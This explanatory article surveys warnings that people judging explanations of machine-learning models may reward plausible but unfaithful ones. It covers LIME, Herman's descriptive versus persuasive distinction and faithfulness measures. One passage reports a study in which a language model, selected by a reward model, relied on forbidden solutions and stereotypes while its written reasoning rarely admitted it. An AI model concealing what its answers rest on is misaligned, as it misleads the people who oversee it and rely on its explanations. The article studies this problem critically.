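# Early warnings that human evaluation of machine-learning explanations rewards persuasion over accuracy

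## How were explanations of machine-learning models judged when the warnings appeared?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score. Many of these models predict well but are hard for anyone to understand. Researchers in explainable AI (also called interpretable machine learning) try to give people usable explanations of them. An explanation here is a simple model, a picture or a text offered to a person as an account of how a model works or why it gave a particular output.

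The obvious people to judge an explanation of a model are those who will use it. Between 2016 and 2018, several researchers warned that if people reward the explanations that seem good to them, the field may end up producing convincing explanations instead of accurate ones. This concern depends on the difference between *fidelity* (or faithfulness), which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and *plausibility*, which is how reasonable the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

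### Black boxes and ways of explaining them

A black-box model is one whose workings a person cannot follow, even if nothing about it is secret. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and carries out some 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. A person could read all of those numbers and still have no idea why the network mistook a husky for a wolf. Simpler types of model can also be hard to follow. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a deep enough decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

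A separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation after training and leaves the black-box model unchanged, so developers give up no predictive accuracy to get it. Lipton compared this with how people explain their own choices, since the process by which a person makes a decision may be distinct from the one by which they explain it. A post-hoc explanation can likewise differ from how the model reached its output.

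Some post-hoc explanations are written as text. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that labels photographs of birds and gives a reason for each label, for example that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. They called this kind of sentence a justification and distinguished it from introspection, which explains how the network arrived at its label and might mention that a certain filter was highly active. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to non-experts. But a justification can be true of the bird and still leave out whatever the classifier responded to.

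Other explanations consist of examples. A program that flags a tumour as malignant might show the doctor the earlier tumours its model treats as most similar.

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most influence a model's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a class, such as "dog", and drew the most influential pixels brightest. They expected the bright pixels to lie on the dog. Lipton cautioned that the map holds only for that exact image, and that changing one pixel may produce a very different map.

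A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to imitate a complex one and then show to people in its place. A bank might train a small decision tree to reproduce the decisions of its loan-scoring network, and show applicants the tree. Since the tree is a program, the bank can run both on the same applications and count how often they agree. If they agree on 95 out of 100, the tree's fidelity is 95%. Gilpin and colleagues, who call surrogates "proxy models", find them attractive because researchers can compare methods by two numbers, fidelity and complexity, which they can't do with an explanation such as a sentence about a grebe's red eye.

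### LIME and its tests

The main warnings all cite one surrogate method, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed to explain single predictions from any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). For example, to explain why a classifier labelled a newsgroup post "atheism" rather than "Christianity", LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, a weighted sum with one weight per word, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. The word weights are the explanation. In a medical illustration from the same paper, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

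The weighted sum has to match the classifier only on texts close to that one post, which is much easier than matching it everywhere. LIME also limits the simple model's complexity. For text, the limit is a maximum number of words, which was six or ten in the experiments with people; for a decision tree, it could be the depth. No person takes part at this stage, so the limit stands in for what a reader could cope with.

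Ribeiro and colleagues also tested fidelity without human participants. They trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features an explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average.

In a later experiment, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them explanations from two classifiers of religious posts side by side. The first classifier scored 94.0% on unseen posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on accidents of the data such as words in the message headers. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of those words, scored 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Asked which classifier would do better in the real world, the workers were good at picking the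 second, even though it had the lower score on the newsgroup posts. In another experiment, workers crossed out words that seemed unrelated to the topic. After three rounds, and about eleven minutes of work per chain of workers, the retrained classifier did much better on the outside web pages.

The third experiment used 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. After seeing ten predictions without explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After also seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

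These tests involved people, but no one in them said which explanation they liked. Each task had a result that the researchers could check, and an explanation that made the snow detector look sensible would have done badly. The husky experiment is small, but its explanations lowered people's trust in a model that did not deserve trust, which is roughly the opposite of what the warnings predict.

### Which explanation is better, and what will the model do?

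Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (February 2017) that researchers largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the possible evaluations into three kinds.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses using the explanations, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this gave strong evidence but was hard to do. They suggested comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help people. *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay volunteers can stand in for specialists. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, preferably one that earlier experiments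 with people have shown to be reasonable.

Human-grounded evaluation covers some very different questions. In a binary forced choice, a person sees two explanations and picks the better one. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. (A variant asks what would have to change in the input to get a different output.)

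The warnings apply far more to forced choice than to forward simulation. People choosing between two explanations of an unfamiliar model have little to go on except how the explanations seem, so they may pick one that is false but seems reasonable. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, and their predictions can be checked against what it actually produces. An explanation that misdescribes the model tends to lead to wrong predictions, at least on inputs where people could not have guessed the output unaided.

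Hendricks and colleagues asked two experienced birdwatchers to rank five computer-written sentences for each of 91 photographs by how well they explained the classification. The full system came first, with a mean rank of 2.78, where 1 is best. A program that received only the name of the species, and produced the same sentence for every photograph of it, came second at 2.92. The birdwatchers were in effect judging the sentences on their ornithology, and their task could not have revealed whether a sentence matched what the classifier had used.

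A third measure is *agreement* with people, which is more informative when those people understand the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) tested SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Mechanical Turk workers learned about a very simple model, such as a sickness score that was higher when only one of two symptoms was present, and divided the credit themselves. SHAP's division agreed with theirs much more closely than LIME's did. This is some evidence for SHAP, given the paper's stated assumption that the workers understood the model. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the model is an image classifier that nobody understands. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, wrote that it is "not helpful" to compare the region a method highlights with the region a person thinks relevant.

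The question people are asked can also change which method does best. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) compared four ways of highlighting the important parts of a photograph, with 43 participants. When people had to name an object from the highlighted part alone, the older method Grad-CAM did marginally best, with 91.7% correct against 89.7% for the new method, MorphoSHAP. When they chose the best explanation, they picked MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. The study classifies the naming task as forward simulation, but participants named the object rather than the model's output, so their answers are little evidence of whether they understood the model. Participants also do not appear to have preferred the less faithful explanations, since MorphoSHAP beat Grad-CAM on automated measures of faithfulness for the same collection of photographs.

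### How often researchers tested on people

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made a rough count of how many papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI based their evaluations on data from human behavioural studies. The list had 23 items on 16 May. They excluded one, a survey of psychological research, and judged five others off topic.

Of the 17 remaining papers, 4 had such an evaluation, 10 did not, and 3 were reviews or position papers, to which the question did not apply. LIME and the bird-sentence system are two of the four, so even this small group includes both tasks with checkable results and plain expert preference. Miller and colleagues called their scan illustrative, and it can hardly be more than that, because the workshop's organisers built the list from whatever papers people sent in.

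Larger surveys since then have also found little testing with people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covered more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences over seven years. One in five evaluated with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, since they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read only the 253 papers that matched. (They also say the 2017 scan found no empirical testing, but the scan's own table shows some.) More relevant to the warnings is the quality of the evaluations they found, many of which amounted to asking people whether a method was explainable, yes or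 no, or whether it was better than an obviously bad alternative.

Human evaluation was still rare in 2017, and prominent researchers were urging more of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim called it essential to assessing interpretability, and Miller and colleagues wanted evaluation to focus more on people than on technology. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, wrote that the community had "championed" user studies, which describes what researchers were recommending better than what they were doing. The warnings were more a forecast of what might happen once the field took this advice than a complaint about existing experiments.

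The four main texts appeared over two years:

- **June 2016:** Lipton cautioned that post-hoc explanations can become plausible but misleading when researchers optimise them to satisfy subjective demands.
- **August 2017:** Weller warned that an explanation can benefit the company deploying a system at the expense of the person who receives it.
- **November 2017:** Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user.
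- **June 2018:** Gilpin and colleagues argued that it is hard for an explanation to be both interpretable, meaning understandable to people, and complete, meaning accurate enough to anticipate the system's behaviour across many situations.

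## What is the difference between a descriptive and a persuasive explanation?

Herman distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations by how they are chosen. A bank that wants to explain its loan-scoring network with a small decision tree could fit thousands of trees. If it shows applicants the tree that agrees with the network most often, Herman would call the explanation descriptive. If the bank instead chooses a tree because applicants will find it easier to follow or accept, even though it agrees with the network less often, the explanation is persuasive.

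### Herman's definitions

Herman uses the term *explanation vehicle* for the form that an explanation takes, such as a decision tree. The vehicle can include a limit on complexity. Herman's example is a tree with a depth of less than 10, which reaches any output after at most nine questions. An *explanation strategy* is the way of arriving at a particular explanation in that form. An *explanation system* is the vehicle and strategy together.

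A *descriptive* strategy makes an explanation as faithful to the model as the vehicle allows. A *persuasive* strategy gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or cognitive limits. Both words strictly describe strategies, but it is convenient to apply them to the resulting explanations too, as most later writers do.

A descriptive explanation can still be poor, because if it is limited to a single yes-or-no question, even the best question may miss most of what a large network does. A persuasive explanation doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the definition depends on what the designer gave up and why. If a tree agrees less often with the network because of a programming error, it is not persuasive in this sense, even if applicants find it convincing.

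Some researchers use "persuasive" in its everyday sense rather than Herman's. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, and explain each one in neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive styles. They then gave 320 people either the predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation. The style made no significant difference to how often people judged the cases correctly. But an explanation's rhetoric can vary independently of its fidelity, and the experimenters set out to vary only the rhetoric, so their result provides little evidence about persuasion as Herman defines it.

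Herman mostly uses "functional interpretability" to mean how useful an explanation is to people, which researchers find out through user studies. That is why Herman could suspect that it is correlated with users' preferences. This term is also easy to misread, because "functionally-grounded evaluation" in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme involves no people. In a later passage, however, Herman uses "functional" for metrics that a computer can calculate without any participants.

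Gilpin and colleagues changed Herman's distinction when they summarized it in 2018. They contrasted persuasive systems with transparent ones, rather than persuasive explanations with descriptive ones, and linked persuasion to a human bias towards simpler descriptions. A reader who knows the distinction only from their summary could easily conclude that a persuasive explanation is an oversimplified one.

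### An equally simple rule that is less faithful

A small invented example separates persuasion from simplicity. Suppose a lender's model looks at three facts about an applicant:

- **A:** the applicant has a high income.
- **B:** the applicant has low debts.
- **C:** the applicant has repaid an earlier loan from the same lender.

The model approves the loan if (A and B) or C. We can suppose that the eight possible combinations of these facts are equally common. The lender wants to explain the model with a one-condition rule and considers "approve if C" and "approve if A".

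| A | B | C | Model | Rule "C" | Rule "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve | approve | refuse (differs) |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve | approve | refuse (differs) |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse | approve (differs) |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | refuse (differs) | approve |
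| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |

The rule "C" matches the model in 7 of the 8 cases, more than any other one-condition rule, so a lender using a descriptive strategy would choose it. The rule "A" matches in only 5. If the lender chooses "A" because applicants expect income to determine the decision, its strategy is persuasive.

The two rules are equally simple, but by choosing "A" the lender has given up a lot of fidelity for familiarity. The rule "A" agrees with the model in 5 of the 8 combinations, and so would a rule that approved everybody, since the model approves five of them. An applicant who believed the rule "A" would also be wrong about something that matters, because the model refuses people with high incomes who have neither low debts nor an earlier loan on their record.

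Simplifying a rule does not always reduce its fidelity, either. The rule "A or C" agrees with the model in 7 of 8 cases, the same as "C" alone. No rule that uses only two of the three facts can do better, so the lender loses no fidelity by going from two conditions to one.

Suppose, however, that the lender allows itself two conditions. Then "A or C" and "B or C" tie for the greatest fidelity available. The lender might choose "A or C" because applicants expect to see income mentioned. The explanation would still be descriptive, because "B or C" would have been no more faithful. An explanation is persuasive in Herman's sense only if it gives up some fidelity to please the user.

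That price also depends on which applicants the lender counts. Suppose that half of all applicants have high incomes, nine in ten have low debts and only one in ten has repaid an earlier loan, and that these facts are independent of one another. Now "A" agrees with the model for 90.5% of applicants and "C" for only 59.5%. The model and the rules are the same as before, but "A" has become the descriptive choice. A claim that an explanation has the greatest possible fidelity therefore means little until someone specifies the cases. (LIME's designers made such a choice when they weighted the copies closest to the original text most heavily.)

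### When one tree fits both definitions

Herman's decision to let a vehicle include a complexity limit creates a more serious difficulty, because the same explanation can be descriptive or persuasive depending on how the vehicle is defined. Suppose a bank finds the tree of depth 10 that agrees with its network most often. If the vehicle is "a decision tree of depth 10 or less", the tree has the highest fidelity the vehicle allows, so it is descriptive. If the vehicle is simply "a decision tree", a deeper tree would have agreed with the network more often, but the bank stopped at 10 because people cannot follow forty questions in a row. It gave up fidelity to suit its users' limits, which makes the tree persuasive.

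Herman's text supports both readings. The depth limit appears in the vehicle example, but Herman also discusses cutting a tree of depth 40 down to depth 10 for the user.

These procedures often produce the same tree. Common programs for growing decision trees work from the top down and choose each question without looking ahead to the questions below it. The first ten levels of the depth-40 tree therefore match the tree the program would have grown with a limit of ten. An applicant could receive that tree from a bank with a descriptive strategy or one with a persuasive strategy.

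The lender's rule has the same problem. "Approve if C" is the most faithful one-condition rule, but the lender could have stated the full rule and been right in all eight cases. Whether "Approve if C" is descriptive depends on whether the one-condition limit is part of the vehicle or was chosen to suit the applicant.

Herman's definitions apply to strategies, which helps a little because it directs attention to why the bank chose a depth of ten. But only the bank may know why. An outside auditor could measure how often the tree agrees with the network and still be unable to tell which kind of explanation it was. The bank could also call its explanation descriptive simply by including the depth limit in its definition of the vehicle. Reporting how much the limit reduced fidelity would be more informative, and the bank could measure this by fitting a deeper tree and comparing the two.

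Herman's 2017 text is a position paper without experiments. It is one of 25 papers listed in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the proceedings of a symposium held on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Herman withdrew it from arXiv, an online archive, on 30 October 2019 with the comment "I'm not happy with the writing and presentation of these ideas". Herman hoped to submit an updated and extended version in 2020, but does not seem to have returned to the question in print.

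No later version of the withdrawn paper seems to have appeared. The computer-science bibliography dblp doesn't include one in its list of Bernease Herman's publications, last updated on 14 September 2025, but the list also omits the withdrawn paper, so it could have missed a successor too. Herman's stated reason for the withdrawal was the paper's presentation, not a mistake in its ideas, and other researchers have continued to cite it.

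### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most researchers now use the terms "faithfulness" and "plausibility" instead. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites Herman for the distinction and, in a footnote, gives "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility.

Herman's distinction only loosely matches the one between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation can be both very faithful and very plausible, but Herman's categories exclude each other, because a strategy with a given vehicle either keeps the greatest fidelity available or gives some up. Suppose the lender's applicants already believed that repaying an earlier loan was what counted. The rule "C" would then be both the most faithful and the most plausible one-condition rule, but in Herman's terms it would be only descriptive.

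A persuasive explanation can also be implausible. If the lender chose "A" to please applicants but misjudged what they expected, it would have given up fidelity without pleasing them.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, state that faithfulness and plausibility do not imply each other and that designers should want both. Their example of faithfulness without plausibility is a linear regression, which computes its output as a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights describe the model completely if the inputs are on comparable scales, but they may not mean much to someone without training.

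Jacovi and Goldberg describe how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A program trained on reasons written by people learns to write good-sounding reasons for a model's outputs, but nothing guarantees that these reasons match how the model produced those outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation could be most harmful in a courtroom, where a judge might take it as the real basis for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

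Some disputes about particular methods depend on which of the two qualities people want. Many language-processing networks compute *attention weights*, numbers that control how much each word contributes at some stage of the calculation, and researchers have argued over whether displaying these weights explains the output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) says that it depends on whether one wants plausible explanations, faithful ones "(or both)". In its experiments, models could make the same predictions with different attention weights in some tasks. This is a reason for caution about faithfulness, but it does not undermine earlier work that sought only plausible explanations.

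Other writers treat persuasiveness as desirable. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, define "persuasibility" as how useful an explanation is to its users, judged by their satisfaction or comprehension. They want explanations to score highly on both persuasibility and fidelity. They cite Herman and warn that researchers who pursue satisfaction too far may persuade users instead of interpreting the system. Still, by their definition an explanation can become more persuasive without becoming less faithful, which Herman's definition does not allow.

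*Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) applies Herman's original distinction to explanations that language models write. According to that paper, most work on other techniques, such as scoring the importance of each input, aims at descriptive explanations, while people often treat free text as persuasive. That seems right about aims. But when a language model writes a fluent reason for its answer, usually nobody has a more faithful version to compare it with, so it is hard to say that anyone gave up fidelity. It would be safer to call such explanations plausible, with unknown faithfulness.

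Jacovi and Goldberg came closer to Herman's idea of a strategy in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where they argue that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. They discuss systems in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor produces the output from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor saw no others.

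They then imagine a reviewer who calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The system wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed". Its developers had trained the selector to choose the words that people would give as reasons. The selector had learned from its data that "Iran" tends to go with negative reviews, and also that people avoid giving such a reason. It therefore chose the negative label because of "Iran" but gave the predictor "disappointed", which would lead it to the same label. If the reviewer had written about Hawaii, the label would have been positive.

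The highlighted word is plausible and passes the usual test of faithfulness, but it doesn't show what made the difference. Herman's vocabulary fits this case well because the developers rewarded the selector for matching people's preferences, and the explanation lost fidelity as a result.

The review is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real systems of this type for signs that the selector did more than select words. They trained another network to guess a system's output from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one system that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, this network guessed correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The pattern of highlighting therefore carried information about the output that a reader of the highlighted words would be unlikely to notice, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used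 the positions.

### Faithful to what?

The lender example measured fidelity by how often a rule agreed with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's faithfulness is more demanding because it concerns how the model reaches its output, and a rule can match every output but misdescribe that process. For example, the lender's model approves if (A and B) or C, but a programmer could write one that approves if (A or C) and (B or C). The two models give the same answer in all eight cases, so each would have perfect fidelity as a surrogate for the other, although they carry out different checks.

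Agreement is good evidence about the process only if models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often rely on this assumption without stating it. Other tests rest on assumptions of their own. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

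*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that finding a better test would not fully solve the problem. Two common measures apply to explanations that name the important parts of an input. *Sufficiency* measures whether the model gives the same output when it receives only the named parts. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the output changes when the model receives the input without them.

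Suppose an applicant meets all three of the lender's conditions, A, B and C, and the explanation of the approval is "because of C". The model still approves with C alone, so the explanation gets the best possible score for sufficiency. But the model also approves without C, because of A and B, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that measures like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They do not regard this as measurement error. "Because of C" could mean either that C was enough for approval or that approval depended on C. In their view, the purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning applies, since its form does not.

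This matters for Herman's definitions, because "the greatest fidelity that the vehicle allows" identifies an explanation only after someone has chosen a measure of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues give a real example from consumer lending. American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Requiring lenders to state their reasons is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short.

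Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices. It compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then splits the difference between the two scores among factors such as credit history and reports the factors with the largest shares. The split uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this procedure amounts to choosing the notice that scores highest on one measure of faithfulness, so it is descriptive by that measure.

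The result depends on the reference profile, however. Suppose our lender refuses someone who has a high income but heavy debts and no earlier loan. If the reference is an approved applicant with a high income, low debts and no earlier loan, the notice gives debt as the reason, since that is the only difference. If the reference is an approved applicant with a high income and heavy debts who has repaid an earlier loan, the notice gives the missing loan history. Both notices are accurate for the comparison they use. The one about debt is probably more useful, since the applicant can pay off debts but cannot change their loan history. A lender that chose its reference profile for that reason would be suiting the explanation to its user, and it is hard to say what fidelity the explanation would lose.

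## Why might human evaluation reward persuasion?

The lender that explained its model with the rule "approve if A" gave up fidelity on purpose, because applicants would find the rule familiar. Lipton, Herman, and Gilpin and colleagues worried that researchers who rely on people's judgments could end up with misleading explanations without meaning to. Lipton discusses how developers tune a single method, Herman discusses how a research field chooses among methods, and Gilpin and colleagues discuss how little a person can learn from whether an explanation looks reasonable.

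### Tuning explanations until people are satisfied

Suppose developers keep adjusting the procedure that produces a post-hoc explanation until users are satisfied, and check nothing else. The users see the explanation but not the model's calculations, so a plausible falsehood may satisfy them as well as the truth, or better. Lipton warned that developers might in this way, "deliberately or not", optimise an algorithm to produce misleading but plausible explanations.

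Lipton compared this with hiring and college admissions, where people attribute their decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, and these reasons often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Lipton's only source for this is a 2014 newspaper opinion article by Yascha Mounk about whether Harvard is unfair to Asian-Americans. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Mounk wrote that Harvard had once used criteria like "character and fitness" to keep down the number of Jewish students, and that Asian-Americans now needed to score about 140 points higher than white applicants on entrance tests. This partly supports the claim about race in admissions, but not the claim about hiring.

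The comparison still helps explain Lipton's point. Most people accept "leadership" as a reason, a rejected applicant can't check it, and the admissions officer may sincerely believe it. Unlike a program, though, the officer may also have something to hide. Any pressure on a program to give good-sounding reasons must come from how its developers built and trained it.

Lipton's technical example was a pair of models, one that learns to play a game and another that learns to describe the first one's situation in words. Training rewards the second model for matching what human players said. Lipton wrote that its explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear".

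The paper Lipton cites for this example seems to be about the reverse process. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), people explained the game Mario Bros. to a program, with advice such as "jump on enemies", to help it play better. But two of these researchers also worked on a system that fits Lipton's description very well.

For that system, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, recorded 12 people thinking aloud while they played Frogger, an arcade game about getting a frog past cars and across floating logs. They collected 225 pairs of moves and remarks, wrote rules that could generate similar sentences, and trained a network to translate moves into such sentences. The network received each move and the layout of the game before and after it, but no information about how the playing program had selected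 the move. Two programs that made the same move through different calculations would therefore have got the same explanation.

Neither of the paper's two tests could have exposed this. In one test, a sentence counted as correct if it matched the rule for that situation. The network scored between 69% and 80% on three maps, compared with at most about 20% for always picking the most common rule. In the other test, people ranked three robots that played identically and differed only in how they explained their moves. They found human-sounding reasons more satisfying than a bare announcement of the move or a display of numbers. Ehsan and colleagues openly called the sentences "rationalizations" and wrote that these did not have to reflect the true decision process. Their system therefore shows that explanations of the kind Lipton described are easy to build, but it isn't evidence that anyone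 builds them by accident.

An experiment by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, provides better evidence about accidents. They studied language models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Developers often train such models using a *reward model*, a second network that stands in for human judges and scores each response based on its text. Ferreira and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution to each one, and instructed it not to use the solutions. They generated up to 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

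Accuracy rose from 75.2% with a single response to 93.6% with the best of 16, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. When the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, best-of-16 accuracy was 15 points lower, so the solution made a large difference even though the written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

Nobody intended to reward concealment. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that openly broke the instruction. But its only input was the text, so it couldn't detect a response that used the solution without saying so.

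The algebra result is weaker than it looks, because the language model hardly ever acknowledged the solution even without the reward model, and picking the best of 16 did not make it rely on the solution more. The effect was clearer in a second task, where the model had to choose a male or female pronoun in a sentence about, say, a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about occupations. Picking the best of 16 increased the occupation's effect on the rate of stereotyped answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgments rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

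The judge in this experiment was a network, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that a human judge who reads only the text has the same problem. When they also gave the reward model information about whether the answer had depended on the forbidden material, misleading explanations became less common, as one would expect if Lipton was right about the cause. Optimising for a judge's approval is dangerous mainly when the judge can't see what the model did.

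### How a research field could select persuasive methods

Herman's argument applies even if no one trains explanations on human approval. It starts from a mismatch between how researchers build explanation methods and how they judge them. LIME, for instance, limits the length of its explanations, but the people who judge them react to much more than length.

Herman expected people to favour explanations that match what they already believe about the model. If those beliefs are wrong, an explanation can get higher ratings by repeating the mistake. The methods with the highest ratings get published, and other researchers copy them.

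Suppose, using invented numbers, that users' ratings of an explanation equal 0.4 times its fidelity plus 0.6 times its agreement with their expectations. A method with a fidelity of 0.7 and an agreement of 0.9 gets 0.28 + 0.54 = 0.82. A more faithful method, with a fidelity of 0.9 but an agreement of only 0.5, gets 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. Of these two methods, the less faithful one gets the higher rating whenever fidelity has less than two-thirds of the total weight.

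Suppose a team starts from the more faithful method and finds a change that raises agreement by 0.1 and lowers fidelity by 0.1. The rating goes up by 0.02, so the team publishes. Three more teams each build on the previous paper and make the same kind of change. After the fourth paper, the method has a fidelity of 0.5 and a rating of 0.74. Each team reported a real improvement on the accepted measure, and none wanted less accurate explanations. They would have noticed the decline only if they had measured fidelity separately.

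Herman used the term *implicit human cognitive bias* for characteristics that all users may share and that affect how well an explanation system scores. In a large enough study, some of the differences between individual users' expectations will cancel out, but a shared bias will remain, and recruiting more participants would only measure it more precisely. Herman thought researchers were likely to *overfit* to such characteristics by developing methods that suit the quirks of the test instead of what it was supposed to measure. They might also copy a successful method without learning which of its features people had responded to.

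Gilpin and colleagues described the shared bias as a preference for simplicity, which psychologists have tested in experiments. Herman also allowed that users might reward an explanation for resembling their own picture of the model, even if the resemblance made it more complex.

Herman offers very little evidence for the argument. Herman writes that "studies have shown" that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations, but cites no studies. In the abstract, Herman more carefully suggests that people's preferences may be correlated with how interpretable they find an explanation, and draws the worrying conclusion only "if this is indeed the case". Herman also gives no example of a method that became less faithful as others copied it.

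It also seems doubtful that user ratings have decided which methods get published, since so few papers have reported any. Even among the 237 relevant papers that Suh and colleagues read, 109 had not tested their method on people.

Human judgment can enter in other ways, though. Suh and colleagues found papers that claimed their methods were explainable to people because the methods had learned from human data, which is how the Frogger system got its plausible sentences. Other papers showed a few sample explanations. A reviewer who looks at a sample picture and thinks it makes sense is also a human evaluator, though one not counted in the statistics. Miller and colleagues complained that researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users. If this complaint was right, the expectations that shaped the field's methods may have been mostly the researchers' own.

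### Testing prediction instead of approval

Herman's argument applies when people rate explanations or choose the better of two, but it largely fails in forward simulation, where they have to predict the model's output.

The lender's applicants expected income to decide everything, so they would probably have rated "approve if A" above "approve if C". If they instead had to predict the model's decision for each of the eight combinations of facts by applying the rule they were given, they would get seven right with "approve if C" and only five with "approve if A". Researchers who published and copied the methods that scored best on this task would be selecting for fidelity.

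The choice of test cases still matters. If the researcher asked only about applicants with high incomes and low debts, "approve if A" would be right both times and "approve if C" only once, so the less faithful rule would score higher. People might also ignore the explanation and predict from their own expectations. But a researcher can look for and correct these faults, for example by including cases where the expected answer is wrong.

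Herman saw a similar problem in a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. They imagined a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method and a score in each cell, such as how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients. Researchers could analyse the table statistically to find the factors that make explanations work. Herman objected that these factors would be biased unless the table covered tasks, methods and measures evenly, and that users' expectations would be a major source of bias if those expectations predicted trust or comprehension.

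This would be a serious problem if the table recorded trust ratings. But Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted it to record performance on the task itself, so an explanation that merely agreed with the doctors would not score well unless the doctors also identified more patients. Even then, a good score would not prove that the explanation was faithful to the model, because it could improve diagnoses by teaching doctors something true about pneumonia that played no part in the model's prediction.

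### Good-looking explanations of bad models

Gilpin and colleagues raised another difficulty, which would remain even if people had no biases. When people say that an explanation looks reasonable, they are reacting both to what the model does and to how well the explanation describes it. Suppose one classifier tells wolves from huskies by looking at the animal, and another, like the snow detector in the LIME experiments, by looking at the snow behind it. Suppose also that an explanation highlights part of the photograph.

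| | Explanation matches the model | Explanation doesn't match the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the animal | Highlights the animal and looks reasonable | May highlight the snow and look unreasonable |
| Model relies on the snow | Highlights the snow and looks unreasonable | May highlight the animal and look reasonable |

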